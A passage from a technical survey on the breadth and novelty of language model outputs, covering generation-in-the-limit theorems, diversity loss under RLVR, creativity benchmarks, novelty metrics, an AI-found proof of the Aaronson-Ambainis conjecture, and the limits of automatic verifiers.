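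A simple strategy reaches one half in the integer family. When the adversary reveals a new power of two, the generator outputs the smallest power of two that neither side has used. When the adversary reveals any other new number, the generator outputs the smallest unused number of any kind. If K is L₅, only 3 and 5 can trigger these riskier outputs, so the generator makes at most two mistakes. If K is L₁, the adversary has to keep revealing numbers that are not powers of two, and the generator outputs about half of all the integers.

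Requiring the generator to name the language it is using makes breadth harder to maintain. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some collections, the density of the named languages must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to zero. One of their algorithms also names K itself infinitely often, so the density can repeatedly return to 1. A generator can therefore cover a large part of K over time even though it spends many steps working from a narrow hypothesis.

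A density averaged over the whole language can hide local gaps. A generator might cover half of K and still produce nothing on some topics. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore considers lower Banach density, a stricter measure that requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report that this measure must be zero for some countable collections. If strings are points on a line, one generator can achieve the best possible local coverage for every candidate language at once. In two or more dimensions, as with the vectors that language models use to represent text, the best coverage of one candidate can mean worse coverage of another, so the designer has to decide which candidates matter most.

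### What repeats and errors buy

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, treat density as recall, the share of K that the generator eventually outputs, and add precision, the share of its outputs that are valid. If every output must be new, the guaranteed recall is one half, because the generator has to produce strings before the adversary does. If any fixed share of the outputs, however small, may be repeats, recall and precision can both equal 1. For example, the generator can spend one step in a hundred copying the adversary's strings in order. It falls further and further behind, but over an infinite game it copies every string.

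Allowing errors can increase recall when the adversary withholds most of K. If it reveals only 2% of the language, a generator that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee a recall of only 1%. Strauss and colleagues show that the guarantee rises to 98% if errors may continue forever at a rate that falls towards zero, as when they occur only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The generator can use these increasingly rare steps to try every possible string in turn, so it eventually outputs everything the adversary has withheld. This notion of recall is generous, since a string counts in full even if the generator outputs it only once in a trillion steps.

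For collections too large to fit in a list, the permitted error rate can determine whether valid generation is possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that some of these collections require infinitely many errors, although at a rate that falls to zero. For every positive error rate, it also constructs a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. Allowing more errors does not always increase breadth, since for one collection valid generation is possible at zero density and no error rate raises it.

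For other collections, no tolerance for errors is enough. Suppose the positive integers are paired as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and K contains exactly one number from each pair, chosen arbitrarily. The numbers already shown give no information about the remaining pairs. Whenever the generator outputs a number from a pair that the adversary has not yet used, the adversary can put the other number in K, so the generator is never right.

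### What the theorems leave out

These results describe what happens eventually and in general put no limit on how long it takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan can state in advance how many examples are enough for a finite collection, but for an infinite one the generator may make any number of errors before its outputs become valid.

Most of the results also do not account for how much computation is needed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a version of their algorithm that needs only a program to test whether a string belongs to a given candidate language, but it still requires an explicit list of languages. The density theorems allow the generator to be any mathematical function, including one that no computer could evaluate.

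The generator's probabilities are a more serious omission. In the theorems, a string is either possible or impossible for the generator, but softmax makes every string possible. If the definitions are applied literally, a language model has full breadth and is never consistent. The theorems become informative only if one treats very small probabilities as zero, and the conclusion can then depend on the cutoff. Kalavasis and colleagues draw the training data from a probability distribution, but their definitions concern only which strings the generator can produce, not how often.

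Most work on breadth also leaves out prompts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their basic result to a game in which the adversary also supplies the beginning of a string and the generator must complete it. The extension holds for any countable collection if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of every prompt. But prompts make the task harder. For example, two languages might both contain every string beginning with *a*, while one also contains the odd-length strings beginning with *b* and the other contains the even-length ones. The adversary can show any number of strings beginning with *a* before giving *b* as the prompt, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct completion.

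### Pass@k as a measure of breadth

Nobody can list every valid proof or program, so experimenters estimate a model's breadth by sampling. The usual measure is pass@k for a large k such as 256, averaged over a set of problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p per sample, pass@256 is close to 1 unless p is very small, so the average approximates the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

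Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 60%. The base model has the higher pass@k from k = 18 onward.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved after one correct answer, so as a measure of breadth it cannot detect the loss of alternative solutions. It can also reward guessing when the verifier checks only the final answer. For example, the answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@256 of about 23%.

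Yue and colleagues used this measure in 2025 to argue that RLVR mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent and does not extend what the model can solve. They drew many samples per problem from RLVR models and their base models, and compared pass@k from k = 1 up to large values. They also compared which problems each model could solve, and used perplexity to check how probable the RLVR models' solutions were under the base models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the study found that RLVR often improved pass@1 but left pass@k at large k close to the base model's or below it.

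The size of the loss varies between experiments. When Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with ordinary RLVR, pass@256 ended only 0.5 percentage points below the base models on average. MaxRL also needs fewer samples than GRPO to reach a given pass@k. These results suggest that learning from a verifier does not inherently cause a large loss.

### The overtraining account

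In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for 20 passes over a set of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. The share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven of the eight times rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems continued to rise, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%.

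The later passes barely improved accuracy but reduced breadth. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The slope of pass@k explains why training on solvable problems cannot raise it much. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. If p rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, pass@256 rises from 23% to 40%. If p is 1/8, pass@256 is within about one part in 700 trillion of 1, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Chen and colleagues infer that even one success in eight attempts means a problem's pass@256 is effectively at its maximum. This is slightly overstated, because a problem with p = 1% still has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%.

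One test of the account restricted updates to problems with a given number of successes. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes reduced it, and the reduction grew with the number of successes. An update on eight failures can only push the model away from those answers, since there is no correct one to reinforce. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from such a group because all the rewards are equal.

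Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in ordinary RLVR, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Their experiment with selected training problems is therefore stronger evidence that RLVR can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

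### Teaching a few solutions to unsolved problems

Cai and colleagues give the model some correct solutions written by a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sample up to 256 answers to every training problem and grade its difficulty by how many attempts the model takes to solve it. They then choose ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it does not solve within 256 attempts, and fine-tune it on the teacher's solutions. Finally, they apply GRPO to a range of problems difficult enough to be useful but not so difficult that every attempt fails.

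The five models' average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' average, and pass@1 improved for every model. Each round used twenty worked solutions, far fewer than ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations uses, so the result suggests that a small amount of outside help can give reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

The result is consistent with the narrower claim that a verifier alone rarely introduces new solutions. Here the new solutions came from the teacher, and the gains show that combining a teacher with a verifier can overcome the limit that Yue and colleagues described.

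### Losing the opening or losing the skill

A model might stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, to distinguish these explanations. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the opening "4 ×" can lead to 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or to 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure breadth directly as the share of all solutions that a model found in 320 attempts.

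They studied two models of 3 billion parameters, one trained with PPO and the other with GRPO.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

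Breadth rose at first under PPO and then fell. The base model did worst on every measure, largely because fewer than 3% of its outputs followed the required format, so these figures do not reproduce Yue and colleagues' comparison with base models. They show that continued training reduces the breadth of a model that already follows the format. The late PPO model still solved 64% of the problems solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of the individual solutions found at that step.

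Zhou and Li measured how much less probable each token in a fixed set of solutions became during training. Most of the change came in the opening, before the first calculation. In the PPO run, the log-loss per token rose by 4.50 in the opening and by 0.28 in the rest of the solution. In the GRPO run, the increases were 8.08 and 0.71.

They then supplied the opening, for example "Let me try: 4 \*", and had the model continue. For openings that the late PPO model rarely produced, its rate of finding a solution of that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some increase was inevitable because the model no longer had to produce the opening itself. But the model at step 50 finished only 11.3% of solutions from supplied openings, which is better evidence that training had improved the model's ability to complete these solutions even as it made the model less likely to start them.

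This suggests fixing how the model begins its solutions. Zhou and Li blended the later layers of the trained network with the same layers from step 50 of training, which increased the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing pass@1. Prompting the model to use different methods did not restore the lost solutions, and raising the temperature reduced accuracy. The beginning of the solution was also the main bottleneck on standard mathematics problems for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but failure to complete the solution became a second bottleneck when the reasoning was longer.

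### Preserving equally good solutions

Huang and colleagues proved that an ideal update leaves the balance among correct solutions unchanged. Updates based on a few samples do change it. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated this effect in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, using a toy model that chose among 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones with identical rewards. In 832 of 900 runs, one group's expected number of samples per update fell below one within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of these groups recovered within the next 200 updates. The verifier cannot reward a kind of solution that no longer appears among the samples.

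The proposed remedy is to store varied correct solutions from the base model before RLVR starts. During training, the program checks whether a stored solution has become less probable than it was under the base model. If so, it trains the model on that solution again, giving more weight to the tokens whose probability has fallen most. The accuracy gains are small. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, average pass@8 across six benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO, and pass@1 was almost the same. Rewarding varied outputs directly can greatly reduce accuracy. One method that did so lowered the same model's pass@1 to 5.3%.

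An ordinary KL penalty is another possible safeguard, but it can penalize an improvement more than a loss of breadth. In the earlier example, raising the probabilities of the three correct solutions from 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 keeps their ratio the same, and the reverse KL from the new model to the old one is 0.51. Moving their original total of 0.10 to one solution eliminates the other two without improving accuracy, but the reverse KL is only 0.05. This second penalty is small because correct outputs have only a tenth of the total probability.

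Over the correct outputs alone, the divergence is 0 for the useful change and 0.51 for the loss of two solutions. The penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, called conditional KL, therefore applies only to the second change. It can only preserve a balance among solutions that the model already produces, so it complements a curriculum that introduces new ones.

### Whether theory and experiment describe the same trade-off

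The theorems and the RLVR experiments both describe models with narrow output, but the causes differ. In generation in the limit, the generator stays narrow because it has no way to determine which unseen strings are valid and receives no feedback to correct it. In RLVR, a verifier labels every sampled output as valid or invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that validity and full breadth are compatible when such labels are available, so their impossibility theorem does not explain why RLVR models become narrower.

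The experiments suggest that the training procedure causes the loss of breadth. Expected reward does not increase when a model can produce a second correct solution, and with small samples some solutions can disappear by chance. Additional passes over solved problems then concentrate the probability further. Mixing in earlier weights restored lost solutions without lowering pass@1, and the curriculum improved both pass@1 and pass@256, so greater accuracy does not have to reduce breadth. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and puzzles and from models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it does not establish how much breadth the largest models lose.

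The theoretical trade-off between validity and breadth applies more directly to pretraining, where the training data is text that people wrote, with no strings labelled as invalid. Maximum likelihood favors breadth in this setting.

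## Novelty as a training goal

A model can have great breadth without writing anything new. For example, a program that recited published proofs at random would cover much of the valid set. The game of generation in the limit excludes this by accepting only strings the adversary has not shown, but log-loss is lowest for a model that only reproduces its training data.

### New compared with what

An output can be new relative to the training data, to the model's other outputs, or to what people already know. Suppose a developer removes every mention of Pythagoras's theorem from a corpus, and a model trained on the corpus derives the theorem anyway. The result is new relative to the training data but not to what people know. If the model gives the same proof in reply to a hundred requests, 99 of the replies repeat the first. Novelty relative to human knowledge is the hardest to establish, because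 it requires searching everything people have written, and even that search would miss what experts know but nobody has written down.

Nonsense is novel in all of these senses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them. A string of 20 random tokens is therefore almost certainly absent from the corpus, different from the model's other outputs and new to everyone. A reward for novelty alone would push a model towards such strings, so novelty is worth measuring only among valid outputs.

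### Tasks with a checkable answer

Nagarajan and colleagues designed four small tasks in which a program can check both validity and novelty. They draw on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between two kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity connects familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in the pun "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", whose author had to find a word linked to both shoes and spies. Exploratory creativity builds new patterns within a set of rules, as in designing a logic puzzle.

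Two of the tasks are about connections. In sibling discovery, described earlier, a valid string names two children and their shared parent. By default, the hidden graph has 5 parents with 500 children each. In triangle discovery, the model has to name three points that are all linked to one another. The prompt never includes the graph, so the model has to recall the links from training.

The other two tasks need no stored facts. The model writes a scrambled list of links between points, such as (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2). In circle construction, the links must form a single closed loop when put in order, as these do. In line construction, they must form a single chain. Two lists count as the same if the same rearrangement puts both in order, even if their points have different names.

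The score for a model is

number of distinct outputs that are coherent and unseen / number of outputs sampled

where "unseen" means absent from the training data. Suppose a model produces 100 samples, of which 70 are coherent. Of those 70, 30 are unseen, and those 30 include 20 distinct strings. The score is 20/100, or 0.20. The other 80 samples consist of 30 incoherent strings, 40 copies of training data and 10 repeats. A model with only 20 coherent samples, all unseen and distinct, would also score 0.20, so the score alone does not reveal whether a model copies too much or makes too many mistakes.

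The score also depends on the number of samples. If the first model could produce only those 20 new strings, its score on 1,000 samples would be at most 0.02. Nagarajan and colleagues use the score because measuring coverage exactly would take too much computation, and they note that a high score does not imply full coverage.

### A choice that has to come first

The simplest way to write a valid string in sibling discovery is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But the string lists the children first, so the model has to choose the parent before it writes anything, just as a person writing the pun has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question.

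Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training does little to teach a model this. During training, the model predicts the parent after seeing both children from the real string, so it only has to look up the parent they share. They call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it predicts the parent almost perfectly, and the loss on that token no longer trains it to choose a parent in advance.

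The model must then learn which children can follow which others. With 5 parents and 500 children each, there are 2,500 links between parents and children but 5 × 500 × 499 = 1,247,500 ordered pairs of siblings. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that next-token training needs more data, by a factor roughly equal to the number of children per parent. They expect this disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows. The count may overstate the problem, because a network that represents siblings in similar ways could infer many pairs missing from its training data.

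Reversing the string so that the parent comes first improved next-token training, which is consistent with the argument. But the model still scored far below one trained on the original order to predict all the tokens at once, and reversing the strings improved that method too. The missing plan therefore explains only part of the difference between the two methods. In the other three tasks, no reordering should help, because every token depends equally on all the others.

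### Teacherless training and diffusion

In teacherless training, the model predicts every token of a string without seeing any of the others. Placeholder tokens take the place of the real text, so the loss on the i-th token changes from

−log q(xᵢ | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) to −log q(xᵢ | prompt, placeholders)

The model can no longer use the shortcut because it predicts the parent without access to the children. Nagarajan and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of this loss and the ordinary one, but the models still generated text one token at a time.

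A diffusion model learns to restore text in which noise has replaced some or all of the tokens. To generate text, it starts from a completely masked string and fills in the tokens over several steps. It doesn't have to work from left to right, so it can fill in the parent before the children.

The table compares both methods with next-token training. The diffusion model is a separate network of 90 million parameters, and Nagarajan and colleagues compare it with a GPT-2 of similar size trained on next-token prediction.

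| Model and method | Score | Copying of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2 billion parameters), teacherless | Higher on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly 5 on the sibling and triangle tasks | Lower |
| GPT-2 (86 million), teacherless | Much smaller gains, or none | Can rise slightly on the circle and line tasks |
| Diffusion (90 million) | Higher on all four tasks, by a factor of up to 5 | Lower on the sibling and triangle tasks, slightly higher on the others |

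In almost every setting, copying was the main reason for a low score. The teacherless model reproduced its training strings perfectly when given the random prefixes that had accompanied them in training, so the benefit of teacherless training cannot come only from leaving the network too little capacity to memorise.

### Randomness at the start

Those prefixes belong to a second proposal, called seed-conditioning. The developer attaches an unrelated string of random characters, the seed, to each training example, then supplies new seeds when generating output. Temperature sampling, by contrast, adds randomness separately at every token.

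With new seeds, the models produced varied and valid strings even when they always chose the most probable token. Longer seeds worked better. Without seeds, the Gemma model scored close to zero at every temperature tried because it kept producing the same few outputs. The comparisons in the table therefore use seeds for the Gemma and GPT-2 models under both kinds of training. Seeds increased the score by reducing repetition and had little effect on copying. They did not help the diffusion model.

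Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that a seed lets the model choose one idea at the start. In sibling discovery, the model would then have to work out the children of only one parent. Without a seed, it would have to consider all five parents and combine their probabilities at every token. The researchers admit they do not know why the model learns anything useful from seeds that they paired with examples arbitrarily.

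Later experiments also support adding randomness early. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) varies only the first token of a model's reasoning, choosing among the eight most probable. In models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, this gave a higher pass@k than raising the temperature to 1.3 or 1.6, and it largely preserved pass@1. The result is consistent with Zhou and Li's finding that reinforcement learning mostly suppresses the openings of solutions.

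*PRISM* (2026) replaces the seed with random noise added to the vectors for certain special tokens. The training data pairs the same question with several correct answers, and the model learns to use the noise to select one. According to the paper, a model that does this has the same expected loss as one that ignores the noise, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the model learns to use it.

Both methods require special training. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) and *Gacha Decoding* (2026) test an alternative that doesn't, in which an ordinary prompt tells an existing model to base its choices on a random string.

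### How far the results extend

Nagarajan and colleagues say the skills their tasks require are necessary for creativity but far from sufficient. The tasks are tiny, and the new strings follow the same distribution as the training data, whereas a new scientific idea may not. Triangle discovery is hard for small models under any method, and performance depends on details such as how the strings list the links. On some tasks, even the best method produced far too little variety.

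They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. At the same summary quality, the larger teacherless models wrote slightly more varied summaries on one dataset. The smaller models did not, and the effect did not always appear on a second dataset.

On the sibling and triangle tasks, the advantage of seeds over temperature in GPT-2 depends on a software default that limits sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. An independent reproduction by Vansh Bansal helped to reveal this. In sibling discovery, thousands of children could come first, so the cutoff excludes most of them, but a new seed can change which 50 remain. The cutoff does not explain the results for the Gemma experiments, which did not use it.

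Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, trained models on all four tasks and changed how they generated text. Each model had a small extra module that made a shallow prediction of the next token. Shifting the main model's probabilities towards the module's raised the score on the sibling and triangle tasks, apparently by reducing copying. Shifting them away raised it on the circle and line tasks, where more outputs could then be valid. On every task, the best combination of shift and temperature beat the best temperature alone. A low score can therefore result from how a model generates text as well as from its training loss. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, have since used the sibling task to compare next-token and multi-token training with training to predict a summary of the text to come.

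Evidence from larger models gives less reason to expect big gains. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) trained models of 7 billion parameters to predict two or four upcoming tokens at each position, a milder change than teacherless training. Predicting two tokens left accuracy on multiple-choice tests unchanged, and predicting four reduced it a little. On one collection of news summaries, overlap with reference summaries rose by 0.17 to 0.70 points. Predicting more tokens also doesn't always teach a model to plan. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state. The model solved every version of a path-finding puzzle that requires looking ahead, and none of the multi-token methods in the comparison did.

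### Measuring novelty in open text

Outside such tasks, researchers have to decide what counts as a copy. The simplest measure is the share of a text's n-grams, or sequences of n words, that do not occur in the training data. A paraphrase counts as new under this measure, which also becomes less informative as n grows, because long sequences rarely match exactly even when the content is the same.

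Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They define the novelty of an output y as

the minimum, over all documents d in the corpus, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

Here φ is a network that turns a text into a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In practice, the program retrieves the 100 closest passages from the corpus, compares them with pieces of the output and takes the highest similarity. It then divides this by the typical similarity for human writing outside the corpus. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher result means it is less novel.

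Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, small models whose training corpora are fully public. SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a passage of human writing. Both models stayed closer to the corpus when they had no passage to continue. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the outputs more novel. Since nonsense would also score as novel, the comparisons on mathematics and factual questions include only correct answers. This filter requires a known answer, so it can't be applied to stories.

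*GENIE* (2026) measures the novelty of stories relative to a stated population, here 3,404 stories by 21 language models. A model writes questions about each prompt, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each question to a feature such as plot, setting or style. Another model answers the questions for every story and rates how similar the answers are. A story's novelty on a feature is how much its answers differ, on average, from the population's. The procedure first discards incoherent stories, which would otherwise score as highly novel.

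To compare this measure with others, the researchers changed one feature of a story at a time and, separately, paraphrased stories. The table gives the effect on each measure in standard deviations. A good measure of novelty in content should respond to a new plot or setting but not to a paraphrase.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
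| Cosine distance between whole stories | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Novelty of n-grams | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| How poorly the text compresses | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

The n-gram measure changes more when a story is reworded than when it is given a new plot. So does cosine distance, although its change under paraphrase is negligible by the paper's statistical test. GENIE separates content from wording much better, but its reference population contains no human stories, so a plot that is common in novels but rare in model-written stories would count as new. The researchers have tested GENIE only on fiction.

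Existing methods for making stories more original produced little improvement when measured with GENIE. The methods included asking for several stories at once, writing an outline first, asking for something different from an earlier story, and blending a base model's probabilities with those of its fine-tuned version. None raised any feature's score by more than 0.04, whereas deliberately changing the narrator's perspective raised that feature's score by 0.35. Asking for several stories appeared to work best, but those stories averaged 98 words, compared with about 500 in the population.

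### Rewarding originality together with quality

A developer who rewards both novelty and quality has to avoid rewarding nonsense. If each reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the developer adds them, original nonsense and a perfect copy of a good story both get a total of 1. If the developer multiplies them instead, both get 0. The score used by Nagarajan and colleagues works like the product, since an output counts only if it passes every test.

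*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards both diversity and quality during reinforcement learning. *RLMR* (2025) combines a reward for writing quality with a check that the text meets stated requirements, such as length and format, because a model that scores literary quality may not account for them.

Models can exploit rewards for variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for varying the genre, tone and style of its stories, and separately for varying named entities, such as people and places. A model could exploit the named-entity reward by using unusually many or unusually few names, so one version of that reward includes a penalty that keeps the number of names close to what the model used before.

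Training for creative association has produced only small gains so far. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with rewards for this skill. One of the tests, the Remote Associates Test, resembles sibling discovery in ordinary language because the task is to find a word that connects three others. Accuracy on this test rose from 5.5% to 5.9% for the smallest model, from 11.4% to 12.6% for the middle one and from 34.3% to 35.1% for the largest. On a test of finding unusual uses for everyday objects, the creativity rating stayed the same for the smallest model, rose slightly for the middle one and fell slightly for the largest.

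*CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses a base model, instead of a reward, as the source of originality. It builds training texts by switching between a base model, which supplies the creative passages, and a fine-tuned model, then trains a single model on those texts. The trained models wrote more varied stories with little loss of quality, and human judges preferred them for creativity. They also did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

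### The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

AI systems produced much more novel results in mathematics in 2026. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

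f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture states that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree, regardless of the number of bits. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer.

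The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

PSI chose a conjecture that nobody had proved, so any valid proof had to be new to people and absent from the training data. Establishing novelty therefore required only checking validity, which a program could do. The system also needed only one proof, so repeated attempts did no harm beyond wasting computation.

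The proof is a counterexample to any general claim that language models cannot produce original and valid work. It also fits Boden's description of combinational creativity, since it builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Nagarajan and colleagues made a narrower claim, that supervised next-token training learns certain open-ended tasks inefficiently, and it did not cover reinforcement learning or long written reasoning. But they questioned whether a model could search efficiently for new ideas by writing out its thoughts, because this might mean trying every candidate. The PSI system found its proof in days, although there were far too many candidates to try them all.

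It is unknown how much of the novelty came from the model's training and how much from search with checking. Aaronson writes that he does not know what role PSI's system played compared with the model. Both training and search matter. If one attempt in 100,000 produced a valid proof, 300,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Without an automatic check, somebody would have to find the few valid proofs among 300,000 candidates. But searching through random strings would be hopeless, so training has to make useful steps probable enough for a search to find them.

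Training a model by maximum likelihood on existing mathematics can teach it known techniques. Reinforcement learning with a verifier searches for solutions, checks them, and stores the results in the model's parameters, so there is no sharp distinction between the objective and the search. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to give the same problem and the same amount of computation to a base model and to its reinforcement-trained version, each with and without the verifier.

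## Automatic verifiers and what they miss

Lean could check the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture because a formal proof is a finite list of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program can confirm every step without insight into why the proof works. Most outputs that developers want to verify come without a proof, and no program can judge all of them correctly.

### What a program can decide

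In principle, a program that checks proofs could also find them by checking every possible text in order of length. The search eventually reaches a proof if the statement has one, but otherwise it may run forever without revealing that no proof exists.

No method removes this difficulty entirely. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The claim that a given program stops on a given input can be translated into a statement about whole numbers, so no program can decide the truth of every such statement either.

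Turing's theorem also rules out a universal test of whether programs are correct. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program sorts lists correctly. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its list. The second program sorts correctly exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

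People can still verify particular programs. *SWE-Proof* supplies machine-checked proofs for fixes to 500 real software issues. To keep the proofs manageable, it replaces each existing function that a fix calls with an assumption about what that function does. It tests these assumptions on many inputs but does not prove them.

### Checks that can only refute

Proofs take a lot of work, so developers usually check a necessary condition instead, one that every correct output must satisfy. An output that fails the check is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. For example, suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim passes the first 40 tests but fails at n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

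Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this situation one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They measured it on outputs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by comparing several easy-to-run checks with the true verdicts. The public tests in the table are a limited set of inputs with known outputs. The constraint check for logic puzzles covers only the format and the permitted values.

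| Task | Check | Wrong outputs that the check rejects | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Rejected outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% | 100% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% | 100% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% | 100% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% | 100% |
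| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors in its own solution | 12.5% | 46.3% | 95.8% |

When few outputs are correct, a check can catch most errors and most of the outputs it accepts can still be wrong. On TACO, the figures imply that only about 6% of the programs are correct. Of 1,000 programs, about 62 are correct and pass, 825 are wrong and fail, and 113 are wrong and pass, so nearly two thirds of the programs that pass are wrong. On CodeContests, about 25% of the programs are correct. This higher share accounts for most of the difference between the two tasks, since the CodeContests tests are only slightly better at catching errors.

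The 100% figure for tests and constraints is an assumption, because Xu and colleagues treat both as conditions that every correct output meets. In practice, a verifier can accept invalid outputs (false positives) or reject valid ones (false negatives). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such mistakes in RLVR and conclude that whether false positives or false negatives dominate depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its type.

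### Answer matching

For mathematics problems with a known answer, a program extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. It can compare the two as text, as numbers or as algebraic expressions. These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one written in an unexpected way.

One problem is to count the points where diagonals cross inside a convex polygon with n sides, if no three diagonals meet at the same point. Every choice of four corners gives exactly one crossing, so the reference answer is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners. A model answered n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same quantity written out, but the verifier marked it wrong. In another case, the verifier rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. These are the same angle, but the program would have to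 use the question to determine that the answer is an angle.

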